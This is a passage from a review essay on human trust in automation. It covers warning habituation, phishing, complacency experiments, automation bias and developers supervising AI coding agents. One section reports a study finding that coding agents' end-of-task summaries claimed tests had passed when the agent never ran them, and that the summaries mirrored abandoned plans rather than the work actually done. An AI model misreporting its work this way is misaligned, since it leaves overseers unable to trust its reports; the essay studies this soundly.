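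People's eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Within a day, each further viewing reduced that number by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and 0.20 for a varied one. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it recovered no better for varied warnings than for unchanging ones.

The participants had no reason to obey these warnings, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. People installed apps on their own phones and saw about five warnings a day describing the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance. According to the BYU Marriott School of Business's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time".

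The field result matters more than the scans because it measured what people did. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from novelty, since a red or jiggling warning would attract attention anyway, but the slower decline in the laboratory suggests that the variation itself helped.

Paying less attention to familiar messages can be reasonable. C. Brock Kirwan, one of the researchers, has said that brains have no reason to devote all their resources to everything, according to a Temple University summary of his work (2017). An operator who examined every routine message as if it were new would get little done. But paying less attention becomes a problem when an important message looks like the routine ones.

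Some earlier research reviewed by Vance and colleagues counts against supporters of continuity, who expect people to notice abnormal things sooner when they know what normal looks like. In a 2013 experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its message changed. In a later experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. But the participants were online workers dismissing a box that got in their way, whereas an operator's job includes looking for changes.

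### Websites that look right

Fraudulent websites directly test whether people can see past a familiar look. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, Doug Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fakes. The best imitation, a copy of a bank's site at an address with two v's in place of a w, fooled about 90% of participants. Nearly a quarter did not look at the address bar or the browser's other security indicators, which led to wrong choices 40% of the time.

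These people knew that they were looking for fakes, and would probably have been less careful at home. But the experiment did not include a version of the same site with an unfamiliar design, so it can't separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of reading web addresses. It does show that a convincing copy of a familiar page can fool people who are already suspicious.

The flight simulator experiment in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* comes closer to the comparison needed here. People trusted a polite aid more than an equally reliable rude one. The researchers also tested four people with general reminders instead of specific advice, and found no significant effect of how intrusive the reminders were. They concluded that people had objected to the rudeness rather than to interruptions themselves, although four people are too few to confirm this.

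None of these experiments varied how familiar an automated aid looked while holding its reliability constant. That comparison would answer the question most directly. Researchers could train operators on one panel, then give them a good or a bad aid behind either that panel or a new one. Suppose the operators rate their trust from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

| Panel | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
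|---|---|---|
| New panel | 55 | 75 |
| Familiar panel, if it raises trust generally | 70 | 90 |
| Familiar panel, if it helps operators judge the aid | 50 | 90 |

In the second row, familiarity makes operators trust the bad aid more than they should. In the third, it improves their resolution, so they trust the good aid more and the bad one less. Researchers could not distinguish these outcomes by testing only the good aid. They would also need several panels of each kind, so that they did not mistake the quirks of one design for an effect of familiarity.

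### What AI systems write about their answers and their work

Studies of AI have made a similar comparison using the length of an explanation instead of its familiarity. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment was mainly about the readers.

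In the part of the study that varied the explanations, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the phrase and its answer were typically nine words together. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long.

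People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw long explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase. This resembles the second row of the table, because the extra words raised trust without improving resolution.

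Processing fluency doesn't obviously explain the result, since 100 words take more effort to read than nine. People may instead have taken length as a sign of knowledge, as they might with a colleague. The experiment is therefore good evidence that presentation can raise trust more than it should, but only indirect evidence about familiarity.

People who read the models' standard explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at judging whether the answers were correct, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the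 model's.

Another kind of presentation is the summary that an AI agent writes after carrying out a long task by itself. When a coding agent finishes, the developer usually reads this summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions from real software projects. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

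A low percentage is acceptable in itself, because the typical session had 59 actions and a summary listing them all would be as long as the log. It is more worrying that the summaries gave developers so little help in deciding which sessions to check. Where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out of the summaries was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than elsewhere.

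Some summaries also included claims that the log did not support. One was that all tests had passed, when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, but these were claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the rate for all claims may be quite different.

Agents often announce a plan before they start. When they followed the plan, their summaries tended to match what they had done. The further they departed from it, the more their summaries resembled the plan rather than what they had done, with a correlation of 0.55. In those sessions, a developer who had read the plan would find the summary reassuringly familiar even though it described the work poorly.

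Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested no human readers, so their study shows how thin the evidence is but doesn't measure how much people trust it. They cite three user studies by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy.

### When familiarity is a good guide

Defenders of familiar design can reply that familiarity is often worth trusting. Someone who has used a machine many times without harm has evidence that it is fairly safe. Ease can be informative too. Hassan and Barber note that fluency and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives the example of a logical argument, which is easier to follow than an incoherent one and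 may deserve more belief.

This reply is strong because experimenters deliberately remove the usual link between familiarity and quality, so their results can make trusting the familiar look foolish even if it is sensible in ordinary life. Participants in a typical repetition study also have little other information, whereas an operator can usually see some of what the machine does.

How much a familiar look should count depends on how often bad controllers have it too. Suppose half of all controllers are good, and that 80% of the good ones look familiar but only 40% of the bad ones do. This might happen because established makers keep their designs and fix the faults. A familiar-looking controller then has a 67% chance of being good, and an unfamiliar one has a 25% chance. If the makers of bad controllers start copying the panels, so that 80% of theirs look familiar too, familiar and unfamiliar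 controllers each have a 50% chance of being good. The look is then worthless as evidence, but operators who learned to trust it may keep doing so, a habit that fraudulent websites exploit.

Familiarity is also a poor guide to accuracy when it comes from the presentation alone. A clear typeface makes a reading easier to take in whether or not the sensor works. Designers should still use clear type, because hard-to-read displays cause errors too, but they can't expect it to help operators tell an accurate reading from a wrong one.

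Long experience with a machine is a poor guide to its reliability when failures are hard to see. Suppose a machine fails in 5% of uses. If every failure is obvious, the operator has only a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 uses, so a run of 20 without a visible failure is some evidence that a machine's failure rate is below 5%. If the operator notices only one failure in ten, the chance is 90%, and the same run is very weak evidence. The operator still becomes just as familiar with the machine, and sees few errors that might correct any excess trust.

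## Does predictable performance make operators less watchful?

Automation can be predictable in two ways. Its performance can be steady, so that it fails at about the same rate from hour to hour, and its behaviour can be foreseeable, so that the operator knows what it will do next and why. A controller that consistently corrects 14 of every 16 faults is steady, but the operator cannot foresee which two it will miss. An autopilot may follow its programming exactly and still surprise pilots who have lost track of which rule it is following.

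People trust automation more as its successes accumulate, so those who work with steady automation may well check it less. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often they should check it.

### Four gauges and a green light

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether automation that performs steadily leads people to miss its failures. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

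Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored four engine gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. When the system caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the system fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

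For some people, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups averaged 4.5 missed malfunctions per block, which people had to find themselves.

The researchers expected automation with constant reliability to make people less alert by fixing their first impression of how good it was. The results fitted this expectation. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group with varying reliability did better in all 11 later blocks and was soon catching more than 80% of the failures. The average detection rates usually quoted are 82% with varying reliability and 33% with constant reliability. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

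The instructions may have contributed to this. The experimenters told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation. In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people were very good at catching failures and reliability made no difference. Steady automation therefore seems to have affected how people divided their attention, although the constant group did no better with the joystick or the fuel.

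The average detection rates do not support making automation less reliable to keep operators alert. When the automation corrects 14 of 16 malfunctions and an inattentive operator catches 33% of the rest, about 14.7 are corrected in total (14 + 2 × 0.33). When the automation corrects only 9 and an attentive operator catches 82% of the rest, the total is also about 14.7 (9 + 7 × 0.82), but the operator has done much more work.

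### The same experiment with an eye tracker

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson reanalysed a similar experiment they had run with 24 people and an eye tracker. The effect appeared again, but in a different pattern. People whose automation always caught 14 malfunctions detected fewer failures than every other group, including those whose automation always caught 9. In the original experiment, the two constant groups had not differed significantly. High reliability may matter at least as much as constancy, but the groups were too small for either pattern to be firm.

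The eye tracker showed that people with the constant, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the others. Their monitoring got worse over the first three blocks, then improved, and was comparable to everyone else's by the eighth. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this evidence against complacency, because complacency should grow with time.

Yet the same people went on missing more failures. They may have been looking at the gauges without taking them in. Each person also had only two failures to find per block, so a single miss halved the score. A researcher who measured only eye movements would reach a different conclusion about these people than one who measured only detection.

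Other explanations do not involve overconfidence. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model based on networks that learn by adjusting their connections. The model reproduces both the basic effect and the benefit of varying reliability. When the psychologist Jonathan Schooler and the pilot Stephen Casner asked 16 airline pilots to monitor a routine automated flight in a simulator, they found that long monitoring was draining, interruptions caused lapses, and pilots' minds wandered even when nothing else was happening, according to UC Santa Barbara.

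### How often should an operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can show that an operator is complacent without first working out how often a perfect operator would check. Even a perfect operator has other tasks and will miss some failures. They warn, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Moray later distinguished complacent operators, who check too little, from sceptical ones, who check too much, and "eutectic" ones, who check the right amount.

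A small model shows why the best rate of checking falls as reliability rises. Suppose each check costs as much as leaving a failure unnoticed for 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. An operator who checks every T minutes pays 0.3/T per minute in checks. If failures occur at random, an average of M minutes apart, each goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, which costs T/(2M) per minute. The total is lowest when

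T = √(2 × 0.3 × M)

| Failures per eight-hour shift | Best time between checks | Checks per shift | Average delay in noticing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 minutes | 160 | 1.5 minutes |
| 8 | 6 minutes | 80 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 12 minutes | 40 | 6 minutes |

When failures happen a quarter as often, the best operator checks half as often and takes twice as long to notice each failure. An investigator who looked only at the six-minute delay in the last row might call that operator complacent.

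The argument does not excuse the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. On the same assumptions, an operator who expected one failure in three and a half years should check about every 17 and a half hours. The officers went 34 hours without checking, and a ship near shoals has more to lose than those assumptions imply.

Bagheri and Jamieson did calculate a benchmark for the gauges, and it hardly changed with reliability. Whether the automation caught 14 malfunctions or 9, the best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The apparent conflict with Moray and Inagaki comes from the scoring. Bagheri and Jamieson counted the share of automation failures that people missed, so missing two out of two was as bad as missing seven out of seven. If every missed failure does the same harm, people gain much less from watching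 the more reliable automation. By the formula above, they would then go nearly twice as long between checks (√(7/2) ≈ 1.9).

Counting shares made sense in the simulation because the instructions gave the three tasks equal importance. In a plant, the number of failures and the harm they cause usually matter more. But even by a benchmark that favours frequent checks, people whose automation varied in reliability did not differ significantly from the best strategy for monitoring the gauges, while those with constant, highly reliable automation did.

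Bagheri and Jamieson also point out that an operator who checks reliable gauges usually finds nothing wrong, so they get little reward for checking and may stop. They question why anyone would automate the gauges, since a person who looked every 4.3 seconds could catch almost all the malfunctions without help.

### Practising with failures

One remedy is to let people see the automation fail during training. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others had only heard that it could. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare people's checks with a clear standard, as Moray and Inagaki had called for.

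People generally checked too little. Seeing failures in training led them to check more, but still not enough. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some people followed it anyway, mostly those who checked least.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency in either experts or beginners. This is compatible with Bahner's more encouraging result on training, because ordinary practice with a reliable machine mostly gives operators more experience of it working correctly.

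The timing of failures in training may matter too. In a study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what it could do. Training that shows only failures could make operators distrust a system instead of overtrusting it.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that the more the automation did, the better people performed in routine conditions and the worse they performed when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. These experiments compared degrees of automation, so they do not show that predictable performance itself causes the harm. They do suggest that operators who still have to choose the action are better able to notice that something is wrong.

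### When the automation does what it was told

Pilots of highly automated airliners have a different problem. Even when the automation is working perfectly, they may not know what it is about to do. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described this in a 1997 chapter, *Automation Surprises*. An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they expected.

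A common cause is mode confusion. An autopilot's mode determines how it responds to the pilots' settings, and some modes change automatically, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can enter a setting that would be right in another mode but is disastrous in the current one.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The pilots set the descent with a knob that selected an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in the other. Investigators thought one of the most likely explanations was that the crew had wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but got a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a normal approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been less than 1,000 feet a minute.

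Sarter and Woods studied how often pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. In a 1994 experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 in a scenario that tested their knowledge of its flight management system. They could operate it in standard situations, but had gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual ones, when time was short. In a later study, experienced pilots flew a full simulated flight on the more advanced A320. They still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation, and there were more situations in which they could intervene late or not at all.

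In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to confirm modes they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode. Some saw the display but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft.

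These pilots were watching their instruments but did not know when the mode display would matter, so complacency is a poor description of what went wrong. More frequent checks might have helped, but seeing the name of a mode is of little use to a pilot who does not understand it.

The earlier model shows how much an operator gains from knowing when failures are likely. With eight failures a shift at random times, the best operator makes 80 checks, and the failures go unnoticed for a total of 24 minutes. Now suppose that seven of the eight occur right after a mode change, that there are 20 such changes a shift, and that the operator knows this. A check after each change catches those seven immediately. For the remaining failure, the best interval between checks is about 17 minutes, which adds 28 checks. The operator now makes 48 checks instead of 80, and the total time unnoticed falls to about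 8.5 minutes.

Predictable automation can lead operators to check less often yet catch more errors, so the number of checks is a poor measure of how well they supervise.

### Experts and wrong advice

Much recent research concerns automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation even when better information contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants.

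Professional experience was the most important protection found in these studies, but it was far from complete. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Expertise in reading mammograms does not necessarily help someone foresee when the AI will fail.

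Greater knowledge of AI did not always mean less overreliance either. In a study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with little knowledge tended to avoid it and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced. A study of AI dashboards for choosing job candidates found that people checked recommendations more thoroughly when they knew about possible errors, but stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

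In three of the studies, confirmation bias or something like it explained the results better than automation bias did, because people mainly followed advice that matched what they already believed.

Romeo and Conti also describe an earlier review that found automation bias even when people have only one task, especially if the automation's work is hard to check. The gauge watchers had no such trouble, but reading a gauge is much easier than checking a diagnosis. In the model above, the best interval between checks doubles when each check takes four times as much effort. Some apparent bias may therefore be a sensible response to difficult checks, though this hardly excuses a radiologist who misreads a mammogram because of a wrong suggestion.

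The review is a limited guide to watchfulness because Romeo and Conti treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing, and the studies they reviewed most often measured how many people agreed with wrong advice. That measure does not show how people's checking changes over months of steady performance.

### People who supervise AI agents

Some evidence comes from software developers who use AI agents in their daily work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, asked users to approve each action by default. Users could also turn on automatic approval, and could interrupt the agent at any time.

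People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasting about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newer users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more reserved about the same figures, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

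The figures are consistent with better calibration but don't establish it. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Interruptions are also a rough measure of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% were meant to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

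Above all, the figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right times. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, and two users each interrupt nine times, a rate of 9%. One user catches eight of the ten bad turns, while the other interrupts at random and catches about one.

Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because they were calibrating their trust to a better agent, or simply because they were getting used to it.

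Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, more direct test of whether people catch a dangerous action. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

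Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking faster. Still, 13.6% is very low for a clearly dangerous command, and the decline resembles what happened with the gauges, since people stopped looking closely after a long run of harmless requests.

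In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97% if that many were harmless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* refers to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Some of this inattention may be reasonable. If reading a request takes five seconds and one in 5,000 is dangerous, a person spends about seven hours reading for each dangerous request. That is too long to spend preventing a spoiled scratch file, but well worth it to prevent the deletion of a customer database.

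People seem to scrutinize some requests more than others. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may be rejecting plans as much over taste as over mistakes, but they are clearly still supervising the agent.

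## Do software users accept gradual change better than a redesign?

People who choose their own software can respond to a change by leaving, which most operators can't do. Companies therefore want to know whether users are more likely to stay when new features arrive a few at a time than when a redesign replaces the whole interface. Supporters of continuity expect they are. Supporters of redesign agree that users will complain at first, but think frequent users will end up working faster.

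Researchers have run several experiments on gradual updates, and companies have published accounts of redesigns, but very little of this work compares the two.

### Features that arrive late

*Keeping Software Users on Board* (Amirpur, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people like a program better when some of its features arrive later. The researchers gave 90 people, mostly students in Germany, 20 minutes to format a text about the Industrial Revolution in a simple word processor called eWrite, and awarded prizes for the four most appealing texts. They analysed the answers of 85 participants.

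eWrite could change the font, its size and style, and the alignment of the text. Some people had all four features throughout. Others started with font size alone and received the other three after ten minutes in a single update, or one at a time after five, ten and fifteen minutes. Each update opened a window explaining what was new, and people had to click "Ok" before they could go on.

Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I intend to continue using eWrite rather than discontinue its use". A person's continuance intention is the average of three such ratings.

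| | Satisfaction | Perceived usefulness | Continuance intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features from the start (27 people) | 4.71 | 4.51 | 5.66 |
| One update (30 people) | 5.32 | 4.76 | 6.17 |
| Three updates (28 people) | 5.05 | 4.77 | 5.91 |

People who received the single update had fewer features for half the task but were more eager to keep using the program. Supporters of calibration warn that people can prefer the version that served them worse, as they did here.

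However, the evidence is fairly weak. Only the single update differed significantly from no update, and only on a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in just the predicted direction. A 5% threshold on such a test is equivalent to a 10% threshold on the usual two-sided test.

Amirpur and colleagues had also predicted that frequent updates would spoil the effect. They found no significant difference between three updates and none, and took this as support. But the score for three updates is almost exactly halfway between the other two scores, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect.

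### Better than expected

The proposed explanation comes from expectation-confirmation theory, which Richard Oliver introduced in 1980 to explain customer satisfaction and Anol Bhattacherjee adapted to information systems in 2001. According to the theory, people compare how a product performs with what they expected. If it does better, which is known as positive disconfirmation, they are more satisfied, and satisfied people intend to keep using the product.

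People base their expectations on what they already have. Someone who starts with one feature may see three more as a bonus, but would take all four for granted if they had been there from the start. By the same logic, regularly scheduled updates should please users less, because users come to expect them.

The results partly fit this account. The single update significantly raised satisfaction but not perceived usefulness, which makes sense because everyone had the same features by the end. In a further analysis, satisfaction accounted for the update's effect on users' intention to keep using the software.

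But Amirpur and colleagues did not measure surprise, and people who received the single update may simply have had the new features fresher in mind. They had read about three of them only ten minutes before the questionnaire, whereas people who had every feature from the start had learned about them in a tutorial at least 20 minutes before it.

### Tom's term paper

In *Gains and Losses in Functionality*, Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues (2015) asked whether experts and novices react to updates in the same way. Their 178 participants read a scenario instead of using software. In it, a student named Tom has eight weeks to write a term paper with three classmates in a word processor called xText. The paper has to be in English, which is not Tom's first language, so a spelling and grammar checker would help.

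In one version of the story, xText has the checker throughout. In another, an update adds it after four weeks. In the third, an update removes it after four weeks because the maker's licence has run out. Participants then rated Tom's intention to use xText for future papers.

| | Checker throughout | Checker added | Checker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.44 | 5.24 | 3.21 |
| Experts | 4.77 | 4.31 | 2.88 |

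Novices gave higher ratings when they gained the checker halfway through, and experts gave lower ones, although the experts' difference was significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.1, again one-sided). Both groups gave much lower ratings when they lost the checker.

Fleischmann and colleagues think experts judge a program against its rivals, so they see a late spelling checker as something the company held back. This is plausible, but the story did not mention holding anything back, and the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. The "experts" were also just the people above the median in self-rated knowledge of word processors. These ratings averaged 3.96 out of 7 with a reported standard deviation of only 0.45, so many of the experts and novices had probably rated themselves almost the same.

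The researchers also noted that novices' ratings fell by 1.23 when Tom lost the checker but rose by only 0.80 when he gained it. They took this as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. However, the rise of 0.80 compares two stories in which Tom ends up with a checker, while the fall of 1.23 compares a story in which he has one with a story in which he doesn't. Participants may just have expected him to prefer a program that checks his spelling.

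In *When Updates Make a User Stick*, Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues (2015) report a second online experiment in which people again preferred software that gained features later. The effect was weaker when the software started with many features, but persisted when the update was small. Grupp (2018), in *Users' Loyalty to Agile Information Systems*, describes a similar experiment in which Tom books a holiday on a travel website. One version of the site has seven features from the start, while another starts with one and gains a second. If participants reading this expected Tom to prefer the site with two features, they can't have been judging it by what it could do.

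### Three updates, and three notices about nothing

The same group used eWrite again in a 2016 journal article, *The role of software updates in information systems continuance*. The new experiment's 132 participants had to imagine that it was 1980, so that they would not compare eWrite with modern programs. Amirpur later reprinted both eWrite experiments in a thesis, the earlier one under the title *Role of Feature Updates on Users’ Continuance Intention*.

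This time, nobody had all the features from the start. Some people received notices that eWrite was now more stable, more secure or faster, but nothing in the program had changed.

| What people received | Continuance intention, 2015 | Continuance intention, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All four features from the start | 5.66 | not tested |
| One feature and no updates | not tested | 5.26 |
| Three more features in one update | 6.17 | 5.88 |
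| Three more features in three updates | 5.91 | 6.40 |
| One notice, no real change | not tested | 5.14 |
| Three notices, no real change | not tested | 5.80 |

People who received no updates in the 2016 experiment never got the other three features. Their low score therefore mainly shows that people prefer a program that does more. It can't show that people like features more when they arrive late than when they arrive early.

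The two experiments also gave opposite results on frequency. Updates arrived at the same times in both, but a single update scored higher in 2015 and three updates scored higher in 2016. When the two differences are averaged, weighted by the number of participants, three updates score about 0.12 points higher, which is negligible. The experiments provide no good evidence that three updates in 20 minutes are either too many or better than one.

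Three empty notices produced a continuance intention score of 5.80, almost as high as the 5.88 for a single update with three real features. It was also significantly higher than the score for one empty notice, although the researchers had predicted no difference. People were much less satisfied with the three empty notices (3.50) than with the real update (4.72), and one participant reported hoping for new features every time and being disappointed. The groups of about 26 people may have been too small to give steady averages, or continuance intention may partly reflect something other than how well a program works.

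Grupp and Schneider (2017), in *Seamless Updates*, found that telling people about a new feature beforehand had a positive effect, but a smaller one if they could choose whether to take it. Grupp's thesis describes the result more strongly, stating that the choice prevented any positive effect. The finding is awkward for designers who want to give users control. A possible explanation is that a feature feels less like a gift when people have to decide whether to accept it.

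These studies come from one overlapping group of researchers, and none tested a redesign. Their clearest results are about the timing of the same new features, with existing controls left in place. They support continuity only in showing that adding features to a familiar interface need not put people off.

The studies also measured intentions, which people do not always act on. Nobody checked whether people chose to open eWrite again the next day. The readers of Tom's story were predicting someone else's intentions.

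### Google's move to Drive

Most of what companies have published about redesigns is about limiting change aversion. In *Change aversion*, the Google researcher Aaron Sedley says interface changes are the most likely to provoke it because they disrupt habits.

In Sedley's account, satisfaction drops after a redesign and then recovers as people get used to it. If the new version is better, satisfaction should return at least to its old level. A lasting drop means the company has made the product worse, and can't be explained by change aversion.

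Sedley and Müller (2013), in *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch*, describe how Google applied these ideas. In May 2012, the company began to replace Google Docs List with Drive, a product for storing and editing files online. The team took ten measures:

- planning the stages of the launch
- assessing the effect on users beforehand
- preparing users for the change
- explaining its benefits
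- giving guidance and support
- letting users switch between the old and new interfaces
- monitoring the change over time
- letting users send feedback directly
- dealing with their problems quickly
- telling them what had improved

Throughout the launch, Google asked random samples of users to rate their satisfaction on a 7-point scale. Sedley and Müller report that Drive launched "with no aversion", and that users saw it significantly more positively than earlier redesigns that lacked these measures. They conclude that the survey proved the measures effective.

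That conclusion is too strong. The paper includes no satisfaction figures, and no control group received Drive without the ten measures. Google had also revised the design through several rounds of testing, so people may have accepted Drive because it was good. Even if the measures helped, nobody can tell which ones mattered, because the team used them all at once. Sedley and Müller call for controlled experiments that test each measure separately.

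Satisfaction surveys can also mislead because unhappy users may stop answering them or stop using the product. Suppose 100 users give an average rating of 5.5 before a redesign. Afterwards, 80 of them still average 5.5 but the other 20 give it a 2, so the average falls to 4.8. If those 20 then leave, the average returns to 5.5. The company would see a dip and a full recovery, although nobody had come to like the redesign. Sedley and Müller recommend studying the effect of nonresponse, which is part of this problem.

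### Do users dislike change, or losing a skill?

In *Google's Take on "Change Aversion" Misses the Point*, the usability consultant Jared Spool objects to Sedley's account, arguing that people often love change but hate to "suddenly become stupid". A regular Gmail user who has mastered the menus and commands finds one day that the commands have moved, some have gone, and simple jobs are no longer simple. The user may not see what they have gained in return for learning everything again.

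Spool borrows B. J. Fogg's example of a teenage girl who enjoys every moment of the changes her first mobile phone brings. Sedley and Müller use almost the same example to make the opposite point, that getting a first smartphone has nothing to do with change aversion because the owner had no earlier one to give up. Both sides expect her to be happy, so the example can't settle the argument.

Sedley and Spool also agree more than Spool's title suggests. Sedley had already written that anxiety is to be expected "when products change and advanced users suddenly become novices". They differ more about the remedy. Sedley's advice is mostly about how to introduce a new design, while Spool wants companies to plan so far ahead that new functions fit in as if they had always been there. Spool quotes a project manager who wants users to notice nothing the day after a launch.

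An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If people mind losing a skill, they should complain most about the commands that have become slower to use, and stop complaining once they are fast again. They should hardly mind a new colour scheme that leaves every command in place. If they dislike change itself, the colour scheme should annoy them too, and becoming good at the new version should not reduce their annoyance much.

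Spool offers no data, but the argument is at least consistent with how people reacted to losing a feature in the term paper study, and with complaints about a 2019 update to Spotify, the music service. The update altered or removed eight features. Users lost the alphabetical scroll bar and could no longer download individual songs for offline listening. According to Scoop's *The subtle ways Spotify tells us what to listen to*, forums received thousands of comments about the update, most of them hostile. Researchers who studied the update concluded that it interfered with how people organised and found their own music, which suggests that many of the complaints were about real losses.

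However, people who post on forums are not typical users, and a hostile comment doesn't show that its author stopped using the software. The same caution applies to studies such as Kraievskyi (2025), which used sentiment analysis on reactions to a Spotify redesign in March 2023.

Spotify has also tried to reduce such reactions. It redesigned Your Library, where its app keeps people's saved music and podcasts, to make things easier to find, according to *Spotify's Your Library Redesign* (2021). *Minimizing change aversion through mixed methods research* (Pettersson, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a redesign of Your Library as a case study. A case like this can suggest useful precautions, but one launch is weak evidence of whether smaller steps would have gone better.

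### Small changes can break habits too

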